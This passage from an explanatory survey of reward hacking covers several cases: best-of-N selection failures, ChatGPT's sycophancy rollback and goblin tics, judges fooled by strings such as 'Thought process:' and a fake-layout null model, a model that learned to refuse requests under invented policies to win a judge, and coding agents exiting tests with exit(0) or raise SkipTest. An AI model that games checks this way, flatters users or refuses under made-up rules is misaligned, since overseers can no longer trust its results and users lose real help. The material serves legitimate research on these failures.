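Gui and colleagues also checked whether the highest-rated answers were worse than average in a public dataset with 32 answers to each prompt, written by four chat models. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of five tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. For each of the 65 pairings, they compared the four answers the reward model rated highest for each prompt with the average answer. In six pairings, the top four were correct less often than average. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

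| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best N | Fall in correctness from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

The falls for Skywork and the smaller InternLM2 model could be due to chance. Only Eurus clearly showed the classic rise and then fall. Four of the six reward models ranked programs worse than a coin toss would, and for those four the best choice was N = 1, which means not using the reward model at all. These failures therefore look more like reward models that judged code badly throughout than a good reward model with a rare, extreme error.

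This also explains why a measure of the top end predicted trouble only slightly better than ordinary rank accuracy. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each pairing in half, chose a limit on N using one half and tested it on the other. The limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on MBPP+. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the limit helped than to one where it didn't. The top-end measure scored 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

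The spread of the highest ratings scored 0.355, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. So an investigator needs to know whether the answers with extreme ratings are correct, not just that some ratings are extreme.

With only 32 answers per prompt, the dataset is a weak test for rare exploits. The outcome also depended on which chat model wrote the answers. The four programs that Eurus rated highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

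### One cause or many

These studies show the ratings and the N at which selection fails, but they don't divide the error into components. As with the overoptimisation curves, the same V(N) can come from either pattern. In the example above with a crossover at 23 samples, the standard deviation of 1.4 in the ratings of wrong answers could come from one feature or from 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the features are normally distributed, the ratings are too, and V(N) is identical in both cases. Removing the single feature would end the failure, while removing one of the 100 would only move the crossover from about 23 samples to about 25.

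In Gui and colleagues' code data, the highest-rated wrong programs were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs, and 13 percentage points more of them had text outside the code. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python and to include a description of the function. This looks more like general polish than a single trick, but the researchers didn't test whether changing any of these features would change the ratings, and a feature they didn't measure could matter more.

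In a separate experiment, four reward models rated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. None showed a clear fall in correctness when given both question and answer. When a reward model called Tulu was given only the answer, presented as if a user had written it, correctness peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6.0 points at N = 256. The researchers then removed this unusual format as a possible cause by restoring the usual two messages, with a placeholder instead of the question. The drop shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. The unusual format, which the researchers had introduced themselves, was therefore probably a main cause of the larger drop.

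In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a robot's scoring system. A model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements proposed up to 75 movements at each decision, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. In one version, the researchers added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. Two other versions each had a single systematic fault, with the simulated arm responding too weakly to commands in one and too strongly in the other.

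In all three versions, larger N led the system to choose more movements that the faulty simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. From N = 5 to N = 75, the number rose from 95 to 161 with random noise, from 17 to 50 with the weak arm, and from 16 to 42 with the strong arm. The noise count used a different selection rule, so its size isn't comparable with the others. Random noise has no consistent flaw to exploit, but selection still favoured dangerous movements that random errors made look safe.

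Selection still helped on average despite the errors. Across 60 test cases, the robot completed its task safely 43.8 per cent of the time without selection. With the faulty simulators, this rose to 47.0 per cent at N = 75, compared with 49.8 per cent for an accurate one. The worst results came from particular tasks. With random noise, safe completion of a task of handing over a soda can fell from 50 per cent at N = 5 to 10 per cent at N = 75, though each figure comes from only ten runs.

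### Limiting N and changing the selection rule

The simplest response is to draw fewer answers. In the six code pairings, the limits on N that Gui and colleagues chose raised correctness on held-out prompts by an average of 9.2 points over N = 32. Across all 65 pairings, the gain was only 0.9 points, because most reward models didn't need a limit. Choosing the limit requires a sample of answers already marked correct or wrong.

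Yano and colleagues avoid this requirement by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the ratings as answers arrive. They assume the distribution with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stop sampling once the estimated crossover has passed. For the Skywork model whose accuracy on the hacked problems fell from 16 to 5 per cent, stopping early kept accuracy at 9 per cent. Across all problems, it used 28 per cent fewer samples with almost no loss of accuracy. The method can go wrong if wrong answers have the higher average rating, which happened in 11 per cent of cases.

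A softer rule keeps N large but picks an answer at random, with higher-rated answers more likely to be picked. Khattar and colleagues found that a moderate version of this rule raised safe completion by about four points for both faulty arms, but by only about one point for random noise.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the softness of selection for each prompt. It moves between a rule whose weights grow exponentially with the rating and one whose weights grow linearly. With ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 and a typical scale of 0.1, the exponential rule makes the better-rated answer 55 times as likely to be chosen as the other, while the linear rule makes it less than twice as likely. The method uses the Hill estimator to measure how heavy the tail of the top ratings is, and moves towards the linear rule when the tail is heavy. The paper uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers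 have ratings close to the maximum, which differs from the usual definition.

In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and conversation, with N up to 1,024, ordinary best-of-N often improved and then declined, while the linear rule stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached higher true performance than the linear rule, without the later decline seen in ordinary best-of-N. However, it uses only the ratings, and the work on correct and wrong answers suggests that this can mislead, because a cluster of high ratings is harmless if most of those answers are correct. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their tail estimates can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers.

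In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the ratings of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions are less accurate for unusual answers, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the rating. On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at N = 512.

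In one example, the reward model ranked a long answer first out of 1,000, although it was wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty for unusualness moved it to 996th. Because the penalty relies on a single number, it can catch many different errors without anyone having to identify them, but an investigator can't tell from that number which error was responsible.

On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent at N = 512 when answers were selected by reward model score alone. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so guessing should do much better than that. Missing or badly formatted answers may explain much of the fall, which would make it another case with one main cause, but Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were of that kind. The best method on this benchmark selected the most typical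 answer without using the reward model, and was correct 22.1 per cent of the time at N = 512.

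## Two ChatGPT incidents: flattery and goblins

The stylistic biases measured in reward models also reach products with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people, and a year later it explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. In both cases, small incentives in training slightly changed many answers. OpenAI traced the goblins to one reward signal. It attributed the flattery to several changes acting together, although other evidence points mainly to one of them.

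### What went into the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one updated model. They train the model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's final behaviour depends on which sources the engineers include and how they weight them.

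The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, had increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't explain how fresher data might have contributed.

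The updated model did more than pay compliments. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

### Why the tests missed it

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared how some users responded to these versions in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

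OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good too. But none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI says these tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model earns more reward in training and then does better in the test.

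Choosing the winner among candidate models may also have added to the flattery. This works like best-of-N selection applied to models instead of answers. Suppose five candidates are equally capable and differ only by chance in how much they flatter. If users like flattery, the most flattering candidate tends to win, even if all five had the same training rewards. A list of training changes would not include this cause.

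OpenAI reports that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considers this the company's biggest mistake.

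OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

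### Several small changes or one signal

OpenAI's explanation changed within days. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account attributed it to the combined changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found one cause: training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

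These explanations are compatible. In an invented example, a flattering answer originally earns 2.0 points less than a plain one. The feedback change adds 1.2 points to the flattering answer, and the memory and data changes add 0.5 each.

| Changes included | Flattering answer's reward minus the plain answer's |
|---|---|
| None | −2.0 |
| Feedback | −0.8 |
| Memory | −1.5 |
| Fresher data | −1.5 |
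| Feedback and memory | −0.3 |
| Feedback and fresher data | −0.3 |
| Memory and fresher data | −1.0 |
| All three | +0.2 |

Reinforcement learning makes flattery more common only when the difference is positive. No single change makes it positive, so engineers who tested each change alone would see nothing wrong. The feedback change accounts for 55 per cent of the total shift, so it is the main cause. But leaving out any one of the three changes would have prevented the problem, so each could look like the whole cause.

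The weakening of the primary signal may not be a separate cause either. If the reward signals' weights add up to 100 per cent, adding a signal with a weight of 20 per cent reduces another's weight from 80 per cent to 64 per cent. A feedback reward could therefore both encourage flattery directly and dilute the signal that discouraged it. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how large either effect was.

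The previous version of GPT-4o is evidence that the new feedback reward was not the only cause of the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Something other than the April reward must have made GG flatter people. But feedback may have influenced GG in another way, because OpenAI's first account describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of its training.

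The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the update. The prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", and the wording changed after the rollback. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit is only weak evidence that the old prompt was responsible, because an instruction to stop flattering people could reduce flattery whatever its cause. The rollback doesn't separate the causes either, because it removed all the changes at once.

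The user-feedback signal is the best-supported candidate for the main cause. OpenAI singled it out in both of its accounts and in the internal review, and it is clear how the signal could have rewarded flattery. However, nobody has published how much of the flattery it caused. To measure that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the feedback reward, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much flattery remained. It would then have to do the same for the other changes, including those it never named. Until then, "many small changes" plausibly describes the update, but how much each change mattered is a guess.

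### Where the goblins appeared

The evidence about the goblins is better, partly because counting a word is easier than measuring flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

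These percentages describe growth, so a word can become 2.75 times as common and still be rare. OpenAI didn't consider the numbers especially alarming at the time. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and no evaluation score had dropped.

GPT-5.4 brought a much larger increase. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news report with the same title as OpenAI's post, gives the changes since GPT-5.2 for different ChatGPT personalities, which are styles users can select.

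| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

In the system prompt for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. The personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the "goblin" mentions. If both figures cover the same period, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions on average as other responses. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly.

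This concentration shows where the goblins appeared, not necessarily what caused them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality "drove" 66.7 per cent of mentions. But the prompt alone could have produced some of those goblins, without any special reward in training. Training for the Nerdy personality could also have caused goblins in other styles. That training could therefore account for less or more than 66.7 per cent of mentions.

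### How the audit found one reward signal

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs the model wrote during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared how each reward signal had scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs with neither word. The comparison was made within each task because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for more goblins and may also earn different scores.

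The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to outputs with creature words. That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show what share of the goblins the reward caused or how many extra points a goblin earned. A dataset would count the same whether creature words gained a hundredth of a point or ten points.

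The strength of the result depends on how many datasets there were, which OpenAI doesn't say. If there were only 21, the reported 76.2 per cent would be 16 of them, and a reward signal unaffected by creature words would reach at least that percentage about 1.3 per cent of the time. In an audit of ten such signals, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is about one in eight. With 210 datasets, luck could practically be ruled out. The audit is more convincing alongside the evidence from ChatGPT's users, because both led to the same personality.

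### A tiny effect per answer

A reward signal needs only a slight preference for a word to make that word much more common. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If one type of answer earns a bonus of Δ over otherwise identical answers, the best policy multiplies its odds by

e^(Δ/β).

With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used in their experiments on length, a bonus of 0.04 makes a rare word about 2.7 times as common, close to the 175 per cent rise after GPT-5.1. A bonus of just under 0.15 would make the word 40 times as common, roughly the increase for the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These figures only illustrate the scale, because OpenAI hasn't published its β or the size of the bonus. If rewards normally vary by a whole point from one answer to the next, nobody reading individual scores would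 notice bonuses this small.

The errors therefore appear to be spread across many answers, though most of the evidence points to a single reward signal as their source. Each mention of a goblin adds very little, and no extreme answer accounts for the total. Someone who inspected only the highest-rated answers, as they might for a heavy-tailed error, could easily miss the problem. OpenAI found it by comparing groups of answers.

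### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

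The two rates can grow by the same proportion and still be far apart. For example, both quadruple if mentions rise from 100 to 400 per 10,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt and from 1 to 4 without it.

ChatGPT's use doesn't fit this pattern as neatly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew nearly 40-fold in the Nerdy personality but only 1.64-fold in the default one, and they fell in two others. These figures compare released models as people used them, whereas the earlier comparison follows a model during training. The other personalities also have their own instructions, and a businesslike style may suppress a habit that a quirky one brings out. Even so, the published figures don't show how much of the growth outside the Nerdy personality came from the Nerdy reward.

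OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit from one stage of training to another.

- The Nerdy reward gives high scores to playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
- Reinforcement learning makes such answers more common.
- Engineers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given.
- The model learns to mention goblins from these examples, even where no reward favours them.

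Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also found overuse of "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

The loop makes the original mistake harder to undo. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Given the 66.7 per cent figure, moving those users to other styles should remove about two-thirds of the mentions without any change to the model. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out examples with creature words. Removing the signal alone might not have been enough by then, because a model could still learn the habit from the old examples.

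GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy prompt. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to "never talk about goblins" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer objected that this treats the symptom, not the cause. That is true of GPT-5.5, because the habit was already trained into the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

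## AI judges fooled by a fixed string

The flattery and the goblins each added a little to many answers. By contrast, some AI judges wrongly give full marks to a very short reply that doesn't answer the question, such as "Thought process:" or sometimes just a single colon.

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. In one common set-up, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the new answer, and replies YES if the two answers match and NO if they don't. Reinforcement learning converts these replies into rewards of 1 and 0. Developers use such judges where a fixed rule would fail, for example when a correct answer can take many forms. In the other common set-up, the judge sees two answers to the same request, one from the tested model and one from a reference model, and picks the better one. The tested model's score is its share of wins. Both kinds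 of score have a maximum, and a single exploit can be enough to reach it.

### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed the problem when a training run went wrong (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26 per cent of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 per cent of the replies correct.

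In this case, we can estimate how much of the error came from one exploit. These openers contain no answers, so true performance was about zero and nearly all of the 90 per cent was error. Even if the judge accepted every reply other than "Thought Process:", they would account for less than 6 of the 90 points, so "Thought Process:" produced at least 93 per cent of the false passes. If we count by question instead, the same error is spread equally across about 4,500 questions.

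The run included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the penalty for a short, natural phrase is low. If the starting model would write "Thought Process:" and stop once in 22,000 answers, always doing so gives a KL divergence of about 10. With the run's penalty coefficient of 0.01, that subtracts about 0.1 points of reward, while each false pass adds 1. This comparison is rough because the run also rescaled its rewards. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found would be penalized far more.

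### Ten strings that earn false passes

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten fixed replies on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them. The middle columns show the average rate across all ten replies, and the last column shows the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

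| Judge | General questions | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME) | Most successful string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 89.1% | Blank space, 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 54.0% | "Thought process:" and "Solution", 90.9% each |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 3.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", 53.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 0.4% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", 37.3% |
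| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.2% | Blank space, 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 9.4% | 14.7% | "Thought process:", 87.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Colon, 2.9% |

A judge that rarely accepts these strings on average can still be exploited, because a model in training needs only one string that works. On the AIME questions, General-Verifier, a model trained specifically as a judge, accepted "Thought process:" 87.0 per cent of the time but "Solution" only 0.1 per cent. Larger size did not protect Qwen2.5 either, as the 72B version accepted the strings 66.8 per cent of the time on average across the five sets, compared with 12.6 per cent for the 7B version.

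Zhao and colleagues trained the judge in the last row, Master-RM-7B, to resist these replies. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments NO. They added the fragments to 160,000 existing examples of graded answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. The new judge accepted the ten strings 0.1 per cent of the time on average, although none of them appeared among the added fragments. It also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. But most of the improvement probably came from the existing examples, because an earlier judge, trained from the same model on those 160,000 examples alone, accepted the strings 1.1 per cent of the time on average.

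Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict was a less reliable defence. Zhao and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-72B, taking the majority verdict of five attempts. Its false-pass rate fell from 51.4 to 5.3 per cent on general questions, but rose from 87.6 to 95.5 per cent on GSM8K.

### One reply to every request

Judges that compare two answers had already failed a similar test. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" that gave the same reply to every request. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 requests. The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions and included a fake request with two empty answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4, apparently evaluated the fake comparison instead of the real one. The researchers then used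 an automated search to find a prefix that made the reply work better.

| Benchmark | Fake layout alone | Fake layout and prefix | Best verified model in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

People would presumably never prefer this reply, so every win is an error, and the same string caused all of them. AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates to offset the judge's preference for long answers. Because the fake reply was short, this adjustment made the error larger, raising the reply's win rate from 59.5 to 76.8 per cent.

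We can't neatly divide the wins between the fake layout and the searched string. With GPT-4 as judge, a searched string without the fake layout was ineffective. With Llama-3-8B as judge, the fake layout alone had a win rate of only 2.9 per cent, but adding a searched prefix raised this to 95.4 per cent.

One of the researchers submitted the null model to AlpacaEval's leaderboard (xszheng2020, 2024, *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*), and the maintainers accepted it in October 2024. The entry publicised the exploit but didn't fix the judge. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still describes the benchmark as 805 fixed requests with a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard now has a second version, which uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge.

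The newer judge has been fooled too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that each request supposedly broke, and then declare the refusal appropriate. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above o4-mini. The wording varied because each policy was made up to suit the request, but the strategy was the same. Liu and colleagues had added a rule to the judge's instructions to guard against answers that aim for high scores.

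### Which string wins during training

More recent judges differ widely in what they accept. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested one string from each of 14 families on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7 per cent of the problems, but "Thought process:" on 3.2 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5 per cent of them.

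A judge's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of this weakness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that AI judges were more accurate than fixed rules on ordinary answers but easier to hack in training. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges from that work. The more accurate one was exploited in all three training runs on hard problems, and the other in only one.

The string that a judge accepts most often isn't always the one a model exploits first, because the model also has to write it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the rate at which the judge accepts a string by the rate at which the model writes it, and call the result exposure. Suppose a judge accepts "{" 85 per cent of the time and "Thought process:" 30 per cent of the time, but the model writes "{" in only 0.3 per cent of answers and "Thought process:" in 4 per cent. In a training step with 256 answers, "{" earns about 0.7 rewards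 on average and "Thought process:" about 3.1, so training initially reinforces "Thought process:" more.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the study's 36 main runs. In all 12, the string with the highest exposure spread first, but it was also the string the judge accepted most often in only six. Once a string spreads, it crowds out the others, so each of these runs had only one or two successful exploits.

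Another string can still replace the first one to dominate. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the example, once "Thought process:" makes up most of a group, the average approaches 30 per cent. "{" still scores above that average, so it can take over if the model hasn't stopped writing it. This happened in several of the actual runs.

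When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning string banned, another string took over, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. On easy ones, honest answers also earn rewards, so a false pass stands out less from its group. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit pushed training about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

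These runs don't show how often such exploits arise naturally. The untouched model used one of the 14 families in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers first trained it to produce the strings more often. Three comparison runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

### One weakness or several

If one fix stops all the strings, they are best counted as one exploit. Zhao and colleagues nearly achieved this for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics by removing the question from the judge's instructions, leaving only the reply and the reference answer. On GSM8K, the acceptance rate fell from 87.6 per cent to 0.0 for all ten strings, and on a harder set it fell from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent.

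They tentatively suggest that a large judge sometimes solves the question itself and then compares its own answer, instead of the reply, with the reference. If so, any empty reply could pass whenever the judge can solve the problem. But that can't explain every false pass, because removing the question only reduced the false-pass rate from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on a set of open-ended reasoning questions.

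The retrained judge offers more evidence of a shared weakness. Adding the opening sentences to its training data reduced false passes for a blank space on those open-ended questions from 11.5 to 0.1 per cent, even though a blank space looks nothing like an opening sentence. Slightly altered phrases also tend to fool judges; GPT-4o, for example, accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the GSM8K problems.

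Other judges don't fit the idea of one common weakness. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" 84.7 per cent of the time but "Thought process:" only 3.2 per cent, so it did not simply accept any empty reply. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, found many more strings that fool judges, then removed those with special formatting or words that hint at a verdict. This cut false passes from 30.4 to 1.4 per cent for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3 to 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-30B, which also accepted ordinary text.

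In that study, an attack counted as a success if any string in a large set fooled the judge. By that measure, the strings worked more than 90 per cent of the time in 22 of 24 pairings of a judge and a dataset, but the median rate for a single string was 30.3 per cent. Most judges were also harder to fool when the string followed a full wrong solution instead of replacing it.

The new strings still got past Master-RM on about 2 to 10 per cent of problems, so its near-perfect results on the original ten strings overstated how well it was protected. Broader retraining can work, however. Li and colleagues did 20 training runs with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and in eight of them the model collapsed into producing answers that the judge wrongly passed. After they retrained the judge on many kinds of deceptive string, none of another 20 runs collapsed.

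### Judges without a reference answer

When the judge has no reference answer, a model can get wrong solutions accepted if they look right. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K with judges that saw only the problem and the proposed solution. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for one model's answers rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. In a typical wrong solution that the judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. In the runs with the smallest judge, Wang saw no tricks that relied on particular tokens.

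Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool. Late in training, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99, 86 and 47 per cent of the same model's wrong answers.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) traces false passes that involve no fixed string to one weakness: the judge assesses whether a solution is plausible instead of whether it is correct. These errors look diffuse because the mistakes can differ from problem to problem and there is no string to block. Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading cut the false-positive rate from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent, because the judge could then compare that answer with the proposed one. Judging by plausibility may also explain why an empty reply can pass when a reference answer is available.

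## Coding agents in training: a few exploits that spread

Automatic tests grade a program by running it and comparing its output with a known answer. The program often runs in the same process as the tests, so it can interfere with the grading, even though such tests look harder to fool than an AI judge.

In a typical training task, a coding agent receives a partly finished code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. After the agent edits the files, a script runs the tests and gives a reward if they all pass. The script doesn't check how the agent made them pass, and it may look only at the testing program's exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it stops, with 0 meaning success. Normally the testing program calls the agent's functions, compares the results with the expected ones, and returns 0 only if nothing failed. But if the agent's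 code calls exit(0), the testing program stops before comparing anything and still returns 0.

That command is equally short however hard the task is. An agent that can honestly solve 2 per cent of a set of hard problems might pass all of them by using it.

### Two hacks in an OpenAI training run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes two hacks that spread while OpenAI was training a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. The hacks came to affect nearly every training environment (a task together with its files and tests). The first to spread was exit(0). The other, "raise SkipTest", abused a feature for skipping tests that don't apply, such as those meant only for another operating system. The agent triggered this feature from its own functions, so the tests never evaluated them.

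The researchers had GPT-4o read the agent's attempts, including its written reasoning, and flag signs of cheating. They noticed the exit(0) hack at about the same time as the monitor did, but the monitor flagged the skipping hack before they noticed it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explains that the team manually patched the bugs that allowed these hacks, after which the rate of each hack fell sharply.

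Once the researchers knew about the two hacks, they could find them across the whole run with a simple text search. About 77 per cent of the attempts the monitor flagged contained one of them. The other 23 per cent were a mixture of other hacks and false alarms. The 77 per cent figure is the best available estimate of how concentrated the hacking was, although it leaves out any hacks the monitor missed.

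The monitor caught 93 per cent of the exits, 97 per cent of the skips and 95 per cent of both together. If the last figure pools all the cases, the two hacks were about equally common, and each accounted for a little under 40 per cent of the flagged attempts. In that case, one exploit could have dominated during each spike without any exploit causing most of the hacking over the whole run. If the last figure is the average of the other two, it can't be used to compare how common the hacks were.

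Baker and colleagues also found hacks that depended on a flaw in a particular task:

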